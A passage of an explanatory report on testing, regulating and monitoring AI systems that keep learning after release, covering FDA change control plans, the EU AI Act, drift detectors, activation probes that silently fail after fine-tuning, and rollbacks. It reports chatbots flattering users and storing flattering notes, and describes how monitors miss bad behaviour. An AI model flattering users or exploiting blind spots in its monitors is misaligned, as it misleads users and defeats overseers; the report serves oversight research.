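A sandbox result therefore needs an expiry date, because evaluators who have followed a system through 1,000 updates have little evidence about what it will do after 10,000. The developer could reset the system or stop it from learning at the end of the tested period. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which a system cannot accumulate experience for longer than evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. Users would lose some of the benefit of continual learning, but the tests would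 cover the whole period in which the system can change.

One recommendation is to start with existing products, such as chatbots with memory. These chatbots learn without changing their weights, so evaluators can clear the memory and repeat the experiment.

### Whether filters are enough

Some people would object that none of this is necessary, because developers already filter what goes into a model and what comes out. If a filter stops harmful answers, it may not matter how the model produced them.

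A filter that is separate from the model doesn't forget anything when the model learns, so the developer doesn't have to retest it merely because an update changed the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend filters for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but they argue that a learning system may develop new abilities and tendencies that a filter misses or catches too late. Developers also tune their filters to the version they released, so a filter might block things that a later version handles safely, or miss a new kind of failure.

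Several faults in real products support this reply. When Composer asked a needless question or GPT-4o praised a poor business idea, a filter would not have flagged any single answer as dangerous. The problem was how often such answers occurred, or that the praise was undeserved.

Chan takes a middle position. She lists filters that run during use among the methods that might still work, and notes that probes, which read a model's internal state, perform about as well as filters based on language models with a fraction of the compute. But updates can change the internal state a probe was designed to read, a problem that output filters don't have.

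Her other candidate is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's answers stay the same when they should. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way day and night. If the laws change between 2025 and 2030, this test doesn't need rewriting, because it doesn't specify what the laws are. But it can only detect inconsistency, so a car that ignores red lights both day and night would pass. Chan says that neither method has yet been tried on continual learning and that they are probably not sufficient.

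### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with this problem for several years. According to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and does not change after deployment, even if the manufacturer used machine learning to create it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour as it receives new data in clinical use.

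Manufacturers normally need new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would be unworkable for a device that updates every week. In December 2022, Congress therefore amended the main US law on medical devices to let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

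FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls "continuous learning". The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, but they describe what reviewers expect. A plan has three parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners:

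| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should achieve | Retraining for new scanners, with at least the current detection rate |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks set beforehand | Where the images come from, how retraining works and which results stop a release |
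| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | The risk of missing more cases on older scanners, and a separate test for them |

For automatic updates, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers set limits on how far the changes may go and state how often to expect them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). Updates can range from occasional, for a mostly locked device, to continuous. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

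In effect, the FDA approves both the version it has examined and a procedure for producing future versions. Because earlier test results may no longer apply after an update, the plan commits the manufacturer to new tests and sets the pass marks before anyone knows the scores. To address the reuse of test data, the FDA also says that test cases should be independent of the data used for training and for choosing between models, and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites.

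Another rule covers the many devices that reach the US market because their manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Otherwise, the earlier device could gradually get worse under its plan, and a competitor could use the worse version as its standard.

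A plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer foresees. Foreseeing them is realistic for software that looks for one disease, since doctors can eventually establish who had it and the company can count the errors. It would be much harder for a general chatbot. In 2024, nobody planning to train a model on programming examples would have listed "begins to recommend violence" as a possible effect, and a programming test would not have found it.

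The calculation for repeated gates also applies to automatic updates under a plan. If a device updates every five hours and its approved protocol lets through one faulty update in every 100 updates, about 1.4 faulty updates a month will get through on average. The FDA can ask for stricter tests or less frequent updates, and it can legally require manufacturers to notify it when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

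### Whether any approved device keeps learning

Only a minority of AI medical devices still have change control plans. The consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Twelve of them, about one in seven, had records that referred to such a plan. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on these plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

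It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that keeps learning in clinical use. The agency's list of authorised AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, shows only that each device uses AI and met the requirements for sale. A change control plan doesn't show that a device learns continuously either, because the company may retrain it by hand twice a year. MedDeviceGuide says that most authorised AI devices are locked, but this doesn't establish that any are not. The FDA has created a route for devices that learn continuously, but that doesn't show that any manufacturer has completed it.

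### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also allows providers to specify changes in advance. Its strictest requirements for AI systems on the market apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

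Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a lender might document that its model will retrain every month on repayment records and that its error rate will stay below a stated level for every age group. If the model later began to use a new kind of data, the lender might need a new assessment.

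Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The bank whose interest rates help to cause the defaults its system trains on has such a loop. The provision requires the bank to address it but does not specify how much reduction is enough.

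Neither provision applies yet. The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Many self-updating systems will still fall outside these rules. The Act exempts fraud detection from its credit assessment category, and its list does not include ordinary coding assistants.

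### Who is responsible for a learned fault

Advance approval works best when one company controls how the system learns. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which control is divided. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses it every day. The model learns from this use to discriminate against clients, without the agent intending it.

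The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably could not detect it. The original developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could threaten users' privacy. He also expects pressure for rules on how developers allow their models to change.

He also sees a problem for laws that decide before a model is used whether to regulate it. Some provisions of the EU AI Act and of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, apply only to models whose training used a large amount of computing power. If a smaller model can gain dangerous abilities through use, its original training becomes a less reliable guide to whether it needs regulation. An audit before release has the same weakness, since a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory could unintentionally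 add to the model's abilities afterwards.

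## Monitoring after release

If a system can change after its audit, someone has to keep checking it while people use it. A monitor is software that measures a running system and raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its expected range. The alarm may come late or be triggered by something other than the problem it was meant to detect, and an update to the system can make the monitor less accurate.

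### What a monitor can measure

The bank with the fraud model could monitor the incoming data, such as the amounts and countries of its customers' payments. It could also monitor outputs, such as the share of payments the model blocks, and outcomes, such as the payments customers later dispute. Or it could monitor the model's internal state, meaning its activations, which are the numbers the network calculates between input and output.

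*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answers. If the bank's customers start travelling more, foreign payments increase, which is data drift and may do no harm. If fraudsters switch to small supermarket payments that look like everyone else's, the incoming data may look normal while the model misses more and more fraud. Only outcomes show concept drift reliably. The model's outputs are available sooner but are ambiguous, since a rise in blocked payments could mean more fraud or a worse model.

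### The Page-Hinkley test, step by step

A drift detector decides when a measurement has changed by more than chance would explain. One of the most popular is the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that it is mathematically the same as the CUSUM chart, which factories have used for quality control since the 1950s. To detect a rise, it calculates

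*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *K*)

and raises an alarm when *U* reaches a threshold *H*. Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement, *μ*₀ is its normal average, and *K* is half the smallest rise that the user wants to catch quickly.

Suppose the bank calls a day bad if its fraud losses are higher than on three quarters of the days in a reference period. It records *x* = 1 for a bad day and 0 for a good one, so *μ*₀ is 0.25. The bank wants to know quickly if the share of bad days rises to 0.75, so *K* is 0.25. A bad day adds 0.5 to *U* and a good day subtracts 0.5, but *U* never falls below zero.

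The first eight days are good, bad, good, good, bad, bad, good, good, and *U* goes 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. On day 9, fraudsters change their methods. Days 9 to 14 are bad, bad, good, bad, bad, bad, and *U* goes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2. With a threshold of 1, the bank gets a false alarm on day 6. With a threshold of 2, it gets no false alarm but learns of the new fraud only on day 14.

If each day is independent of the others, the long-run averages are:

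| Threshold *H* | Days until a false alarm | Days until a true alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 232 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 716 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2,172 | 11.0 |

Each step up in the threshold adds about two days of delay but makes false alarms at least three times rarer. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) explains why false alarms fall so much for so little added delay. After a change, the sum rises on average, so it takes only a little longer to reach a higher threshold. The sum tends to fall when nothing has changed, and the chance that it reaches the threshold anyway shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

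The change in this example is easy to detect because it is large and sudden. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical AI, notes that the test looks for changes in the average and can miss a change that affects only the spread. If an update makes the fraud model better for one group of customers and equally worse for another, the average error stays the same.

In quality control, *μ*₀ usually comes from a target or a reference period, but Franck and colleagues found that drift detection most often uses the average of all observations so far. With a running average, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline, much as a release gate can pass 144 small losses if it compares each version only with the one before.

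### What to do after an alarm

Updating a model after an accurate drift alarm doesn't always improve it. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on airline data, with the model adapting after each alarm. The detector raised 36 alarms, and the model's accuracy was 48.64%. With a threshold that adjusted itself, the detector raised three alarms and accuracy was 58.31%. Lu and colleagues also prove that even a perfect detector, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. A real change can be so slight that the model loses more by discarding old knowledge than it gains by adapting.

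The method therefore tests each alarm by running three models side by side for a while: one that adapted shortly before the alarm, one that adapted at the alarm, and one that did not adapt. The best model stays in use, and the result determines whether the threshold goes down, stays the same or goes up.

*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of software that predicts radio interference, also found that how the system adapted to a change mattered more than which detector it used. The Page-Hinkley detector took 572 samples on average to detect one change, compared with 462 for the study's own detector. The slower detector made predictions measurably less reliable with one method of adapting, but the difference was negligible with another method that kept and reorganised the older data.

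### Late and missing outcomes

The detector's delay starts only when the outcomes arrive. If customers take 30 days to dispute a payment, an average delay of seven days becomes 37. A system that updates every five hours would release about 178 versions in that time, and the alarm would not show which of them introduced the fault.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a payment the bank blocked was genuine. A monitor can also prevent its predictions from being checked. If it stops a robot because it predicts a failure, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded.

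Naveed and colleagues write that developers often use changes in the inputs and predictions as substitutes for the missing outcomes. These substitutes are quick, but they can trigger false alarms and miss real accuracy problems, as with the supermarket payments.

### Users, weights or serving software

When results have clearly become worse, an update may have damaged the model's weights. But the cause may also be outside the model, such as harder questions from users or a fault in the software that runs it.

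When a deployed system's performance drops, a developer can look for the cause by running a fixed set of requests through both the current weights and an old checkpoint on today's software. If both do as well as they used to, the users have probably changed. If only the current weights do worse, an update is the likely cause. If the old checkpoint also does worse, the fault is probably in the software.

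The set of test tasks has to be large enough to rule out chance as the cause of a drop in score. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), the same frozen agent solved 55% of 20 tasks on one pass and 30% on another. Under the benchmark's rule, a drop is grounds for a rollback, but this agent had no change to roll back.

In August 2025, users began to complain about poor answers from Claude. Anthropic eventually traced the poor answers to three separate software bugs, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

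The first bug began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

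The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English could include a Thai word.

Around the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug could drop the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, but Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

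Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline would also have been hard to see because only a small share of requests was affected. If misrouted requests had, hypothetically, failed 20 percentage points more often, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

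The company fixed the routing and reversed the other changes in September, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. Restoring an older checkpoint would not have helped, since the weights had not caused the problem. In a system that trains on users' reactions, the software faults could also have damaged the weights, because the model would have received low rewards for answers that the software had spoiled.

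InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026, which affected different groups of users at different times. In this case too, the model's weights had not changed.

Outsiders often can't compare a current model with an old checkpoint. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) audited four models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. By the second round, only one, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same access route.

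### Monitors that no longer fit the model

An update can also stop a probe from working. Probes are small classifiers that developers train on a model's internal activations to recognise, for example, a harmful request.

Suppose a model represents each request by two numbers, with (1, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and a probe raises an alarm when the first number is above 0.5. After an update, the model represents harmful requests as (0, 1). It still distinguishes the two kinds perfectly, but the first number is now 0 for both, so the probe never raises an alarm.

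Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens. He trained probes on two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. He measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

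Quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 tests. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters lowered it that much in about 43% of tests, and in 54% when the adapter was trained on top of a quantised model. In about one in seven tests after fine-tuning, the AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. The probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for unsafe requests were the most stable.

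The updated models usually still contained the information. When Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cases, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also found a repair that doesn't require anyone to label which requests are harmful. A developer runs the same requests through the old and new models and calculates a mapping from each request's new activations to its old ones. In the two-number example, the mapping would swap the numbers. The old probe then works on the mapped activations.

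This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan's standard was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose back above 0.70, but the average results were close to the originals. The harmful-request probes, for instance, returned to about 0.95.

The study covers two small models and single updates, so it doesn't show whether the repair would keep working through hundreds of successive updates. It does show that developers should retest a model's probes each time they fine-tune it. A misaligned probe doesn't produce an error message, so when it misses bad behaviour, its output looks the same as it would if the model were behaving well.

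### Monitors that keep learning

A monitor could also learn along with the system it monitors. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tests this with monitors that predict whether a robot is about to fail at a task. The robots run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After each attempt, the software refits only the last layer of the monitor's network to the outcomes so far. A penalty keeps that layer close to the original until there is enough new evidence.

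The researchers replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms under four different models. Partway through, the task and the model's weights changed without warning. Afterwards, the frozen monitor ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. The learning monitor did so 65.6% of the time. The two monitors performed equally well in the first ten attempts after a change, but by attempts 21 to 30 the learning monitor was right 71% of the time and the frozen monitor 51%.

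In simulation, the learning monitor did better than the frozen one in four of five sets of tests, by 2 to 5 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the fifth. A monitor that was reset whenever a drift detector raised an alarm did worse than the frozen one in all five, because each reset erased what it had learned.

When nothing changes, a monitor that keeps learning can perform worse than a frozen one. On the real robots' first task, before any switch, the learning monitor scored 56% and the frozen one scored 62%.

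The monitor also adjusts its alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. The threshold rises by 0.045 after a success with a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success without one, so these changes balance when one success in ten has a false alarm. It doesn't move after a failure, because an alarm would have been correct. When Jadhav and colleagues let it move after every attempt in one set of tests, correct alarms raised it too, and the monitor flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%. Adjusting only after successes still led to false alarms in 19% to 37% of successes when the lighting and the objects changed together.

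No robot has yet used the monitor live, and the method assumes that someone reports the outcome of every attempt. That assumption is realistic for a robot picking up a cup, because success is easy to judge. A chatbot's monitor might have to learn from thumbs-up ratings, and it could then learn to count flattery as success, as the chatbot did.

### A change that passed its audit and later failed

Monitoring also has to last longer than a typical trial period. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) presents a very small system that keeps learning and can enlarge its own network if the larger version passes a check on separate data. In one experiment, the system had to sort short sequences into classes as new classes kept arriving.

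The check accepted one enlargement, after which the model scored higher at first, but lower by the end, than an otherwise identical model that had not grown. Midway through the run, the enlarged model scored 0.57 on an exam and the unchanged model scored 0.47. After more classes arrived, the enlarged model's score fell to 0.18, then rose to 0.37 by the end, while the unchanged model finished at 0.57.

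This is a single case, and Xie's models take up kilobytes while a chatbot's takes up many gigabytes, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But it is a clear example of an update that performed better in testing and worse later. Without the unchanged model for comparison, an observer might have blamed the decline on the harder task.

A later experiment added a second check 3,000 examples after each change. The system still kept a change that lowered exam scores, because the check used a different measure.

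### What a rollback needs

When monitoring does find a fault, the developer needs enough records to work out when it began and what it affected:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint in service, with dates | Restoring the weights |
| The checkpoint, software version and settings behind each answer | Finding out when the fault began and whether the weights caused it |
| The examples and rewards used in each update, with the version that produced them | Keeping the faulty version's data out of later training |
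| The version that wrote each memory entry | Finding notes that the faulty version left behind |
| The monitors' own versions and thresholds | Restoring monitors that fit the old weights |

Monitoring should track a model's settings as carefully as its weights. *HindsightBench* (2026), a procedure for auditing language models, records how tokens were selected, how weights were rounded, and which tools and adapters the model used. If any part of the serving setup changes, the new audit is added as a separate entry and the old one is kept.

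Checkpoints are cheap to store. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours for a month would produce 144 versions and take about 7.8 terabytes. The developer also has to protect checkpoints from being overwritten. In one of Xie's experiments, a new version went into service while the previous one was still on trial, and the software overwrote the copy it was meant to fall back on. The system then served a badly broken model, with a loss of 11.38. After Xie made new versions wait for the trial to end, the loss was 0.65.

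If a fault enters at update 40 and the developer notices it at update 100, going back to update 39 also discards whatever the model correctly learned in the 61 updates since. The developer can't simply repeat those updates without the bad one, because faulty versions of the model produced the later data. For a method such as Cursor's, which needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, most of that data would be unsuitable.

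### What old weights do not restore

Suppose a flattering chatbot has written "the user's business plan is excellent" in its memory store. The note remains after the developer rolls back the model, and the older version may build on it, although that version would never have written it. The developer can search for notes by the version that wrote them, but deleting all the flattering version's notes would also remove true ones, such as a note that a user is allergic to nuts.

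The developer has to stop any automatic training on the old logs before the rollback and remove or correct the affected examples. Otherwise, the restored model can learn the same fault again. One of Xie's designs makes this easier by giving every version its own store of training data and training each new candidate from scratch on that store. A rejected candidate's data then stay in its own store. Xie acknowledges that this is practical only because the models are tiny.

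Some effects are outside the developer's records. Users may have acted on bad advice or copied faulty code into other projects. They may also have learned to phrase their requests differently, which would change the inputs the restored model receives.

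## How far future behaviour can be predicted

A monitor raises an alarm only after the system has changed. Developers would rather know beforehand what the next hundred updates will do. Whether they can depends on what they want to predict and how strongly the system reacts to small differences.

### The update rule and the experience

Developers usually know the update rule, because they wrote it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by an internal state, *z*, which includes its weights and memories. In symbols, each step of learning is

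*z*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *U* is the update rule, *x* the input, *y* the system's output and *r* the feedback. Anyone who has all of these can calculate the next state. But a forecast 100 updates ahead also needs 100 updates' worth of inputs and feedback, which don't exist yet.

The system partly causes its own future inputs. Users react to what it writes, and an agent chooses its next input when it decides which file to open. Cursor can know every detail of Tab's training and still not know how programmers will respond to a kind of suggestion that Tab has not yet learned to make.

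### Four things to predict

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot that learns from its patients, and someone asks what it will be like in six months.

Average performance, such as the share of answers that will be correct, is the easiest thing to forecast. Regret bounds are forecasts of this type, though they hold only under conditions that neural networks don't meet.

A system's answer to a given input is harder to predict than its average accuracy. A chatbot's average accuracy can stay at 90% while its answer about one drug changes from right to wrong.

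The clinic may care most about the chance that the chatbot will cross a harmful threshold at some point in the six months, for example by failing to recognise more than 1% of emergencies. Estimating this chance requires a forecast of the chatbot's worst performance during the period, which is hard to infer from its average performance.

Finally, the clinic could ask for the chatbot's long-run resting point, the behaviour it would settle into if it kept learning under the same conditions. The theorem on performative prediction gives conditions under which such a point exists, but a system can still do harm before reaching it.

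### When small differences shrink or grow

Suppose two copies of a system differ by 0.001 in some tendency, measured from 0 to 1, and then receive exactly the same data. If each update multiplies the gap by 0.9, the gap falls below one millionth after 66 updates. Mathematicians call such an update contractive. If each update multiplies the gap by 1.1, the copies differ by about 1 after 73 updates, so knowing how one behaves no longer helps predict the other.

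At one update every five hours, 73 updates take about 15 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction only to 145 updates, or 30 days.

The same rule can shrink or widen the gap between two copies of a learner, depending on its settings. In the one-weight learner with the squared loss, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − *η*, where *η* is the step size. The gap therefore halves with each update when *η* = 0.5, but grows by a factor of 1.1 and changes sign when *η* = 2.1.

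Contraction also limits the forecast error caused by wrong guesses about the data. If a developer's wrong guesses about future users shift each update by at most 0.001, and each update shrinks the existing forecast error to 0.9 of its size, the forecast is never off by more than 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

In a chaotic system, the values stay within a limited range while neighbouring paths separate exponentially. A growing gap alone isn't enough. With *η* = 2.1, the weight itself swings ever further out, which is bad but easy to predict. The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent, *λ*. A small gap grows roughly as *e*^(*λt*), and a positive *λ* is the usual sign of chaos. Weather is the standard example, because small errors in today's measurements ruin a long-range forecast even though meteorologists know the equations well.

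### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning can be chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who play the game repeatedly and learn from the results, with no outside data and no randomness in the simulation.

Each player plays a move more often if it does better than that player's average against the opponent's current mix of moves:

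d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [(*A***y**)ᵢ − **x**·*A***y**]

Here *x*ᵢ is how often the first player chooses move *i*, **y** is the second player's mix of moves, and *A* is the table of payoffs. The term in brackets is move *i*'s average payoff minus the first player's overall average. The second player follows the same rule.

A win scores 1 and a loss −1. If a tie scores 0, the two players' mixes of rock, paper and scissors cycle regularly and never settle. Learning can become chaotic if a tie scores *ε* for one player and −*ε* for the other. Sato and colleagues started the second player at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The first player started at 50% rock, a small share of paper and the rest scissors. With *ε* = 0.25, learning was chaotic when that share of paper was 1%, 2% or 3%, but regular at 4% and 5%. With *ε* = 0.5, it was chaotic at 4% too. The largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.062,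 so a small gap between two runs doubled roughly every 11 units of the model's time.

Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary starting point. Even when the mix of moves at a given time is unpredictable, each player's long-run average payoff is predictable, because it is always the same as if both players chose each move a third of the time.

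In the model, players have perfect memory, learn in infinitely small steps and respond to average payoffs instead of single results. Whether play settles down depends as much on the learning rule as on the game, since fictitious self-play does settle down in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Sato and colleagues suggest that chaos may even be the expected result when opponents are clever. If one player learns in a regular pattern, the other can extrapolate it and win, so only unpredictable learning or a true equilibrium is safe from exploitation.

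### More players and faster learning

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with randomly generated payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every action, and in each round the old scores lose a fraction *α* before the new payoffs are added. With *α* = 0.1, a difference between two players' scores would shrink by 10% per round if both then saw the same payoffs.

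This forgetting makes learning more predictable. When it is strong enough, the players reach the same resting point wherever they start. When it is weak, they may reach one of several resting points, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically. In a three-player example with 20 actions each, *α* = 0.038 led to a cycle and *α* = 0.037 to chaos. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling, so an observer who stopped early would have misclassified them. As the number of players grows, the range of settings that reliably leads to one resting point shrinks towards zero.

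Players with shared interests can also become chaotic. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, modelled a large population that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. If all drivers learn at the same rate *a*, the share *x* on the first road follows

ln(*x*ₜ₊₁/(1 − *x*ₜ₊₁)) = ln(*x*ₜ/(1 − *x*ₜ)) − *a*(*x*ₜ − *b*)

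where *b* is the share at which both roads are equally slow. Suppose *b* is 60% and half the drivers start on the first road. With *a* = 4, the share reaches 60% within two rounds. With *a* = 10, the drivers overreact. The share goes to 73%, 42%, 81% and 34%, and ends up alternating between about 31% and 89%. Bielawski and colleagues prove that when the roads differ, as they do here, fast enough learning leads to chaos.

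Even then, the share averages 60% in the long run. Each round shifts the left side of the formula by *a* times the share's distance from 60%, and since the total shift stays within limits, the distances above and below 60% have to cancel out over time. But a correct forecast of the average share would not show that drivers in the alternating pattern lose over a third more time on average than they would with a steady 60%.

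In these small mathematical games, learners who react to one another can be unpredictable even when every rule is known, and slower learning and more forgetting can make them predictable again. The results don't show that any AI product is chaotic.

### Nearly identical neural networks

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive real neural networks are to small changes during training. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with the same random choices. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If the loss rises along the line, the networks have ended up in different regions of low loss.

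At the very start of training on an image-recognition task, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different valleys. After 0.5% of training, such small changes mattered much less, and by the halfway point only very large changes mattered. The gap between the networks didn't grow exponentially, so the simple formula for chaos doesn't describe it.

Pretrained networks were far more stable, which is encouraging because a deployed model's updates start from such a network. The pattern was less consistent for language models. On two of the language tasks, the least stable version of BERT, an older language model, was the one with the longest pretraining. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when the researchers trained a model called OLMo on mathematics problems.

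Both copies usually reached similar overall performance, but Kwok and colleagues note that even networks in the same valley can differ on individual examples. So a developer may be able to predict a retrained model's score but not a particular answer. The experiments also trained both copies on the same data, whereas deployed copies serving different users would learn from different data.

### More than one resting point

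A system can also be predictable almost everywhere and still surprise its testers. Suppose an assistant writes each answer in a formal or a casual style. Before answering, it looks up three random answers from its latest batch and copies the style of the majority. If a share *s* of the batch was formal, the share in the next batch is

3*s*² − 2*s*³

If the share starts at 45%, it falls to 43%, 39%, 34% and 26% over the first four batches, and is below 0.1% after eight. From 55%, it rises just as fast towards 100%. Both 0% and 100% are attractors, states that the system moves towards from any nearby starting point. Small differences shrink near either attractor and grow only around 50%, where a few answers can decide which attractor the assistant moves towards.

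If all the test runs start below 50% formal, they all end in casual style, and the system looks stable to the tester. A deployed copy whose first users prefer formality ends up entirely formal. Doing more runs from the same starting points, or measuring them more precisely, would not reveal this second outcome.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think real systems could have several attractors, because stored notes influence what a system retrieves and writes next, and because a neural network's loss has many valleys. Users can strengthen an attractor by rewarding its typical behaviour, and an attacker can push a system from one attractor to another, where it may stay after the attack ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues present this as plausible by analogy and give no measurements from deployed products.

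Some evidence suggests that small changes in an agent's memory can have a disproportionate effect on its behaviour. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight language models with biased and neutral memories. The biased memories made every model worse at using tools, and a small share of them was enough for nearly the full effect. A forecast that assumes a slightly different memory leads to slightly different behaviour would have failed here. The agents did not run long enough to show whether they would settle into separate patterns.

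### Forecasting monitors

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predictive monitors, which would estimate how a system will behave after experiences it has not had yet. Each sandbox run supplies examples for training the monitor to predict a system's measured behaviour from its earlier state and the interactions that followed.

A useful forecasting method would have to attach a probability to each prediction, and those probabilities would have to match what happens. When it gives a 10% chance that a system's refusal rate will fall below a limit, the rate should do so in about 10% of cases. The method should also show when a system is becoming harder to predict, so that people can step in before the forecasts become worthless.

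Pacchiardi and colleagues cite only one existing example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within its context. Changes within a context are the easiest case, because researchers can restart a conversation as often as they like and the weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite no monitor that forecasts how a deployed model's weights will change over months.

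Persona vectors allow shorter-range predictions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. Before training, a developer can measure how far each example departs from the model's normal activations along such a direction. Examples that depart a lot are likely to shift the model's character, and the method can catch some that an ordinary content filter misses. The prediction covers only one round of training and only traits for which the developer has a vector.

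*DriftGuard* (2026) monitors an agent's memory instead. It compares pairs of runs that differ in a memory and scores how that memory changes the agent's next action, its security and its success at the task. This can identify a harmful memory, but only once that memory exists.

### Designing a system to be predictable

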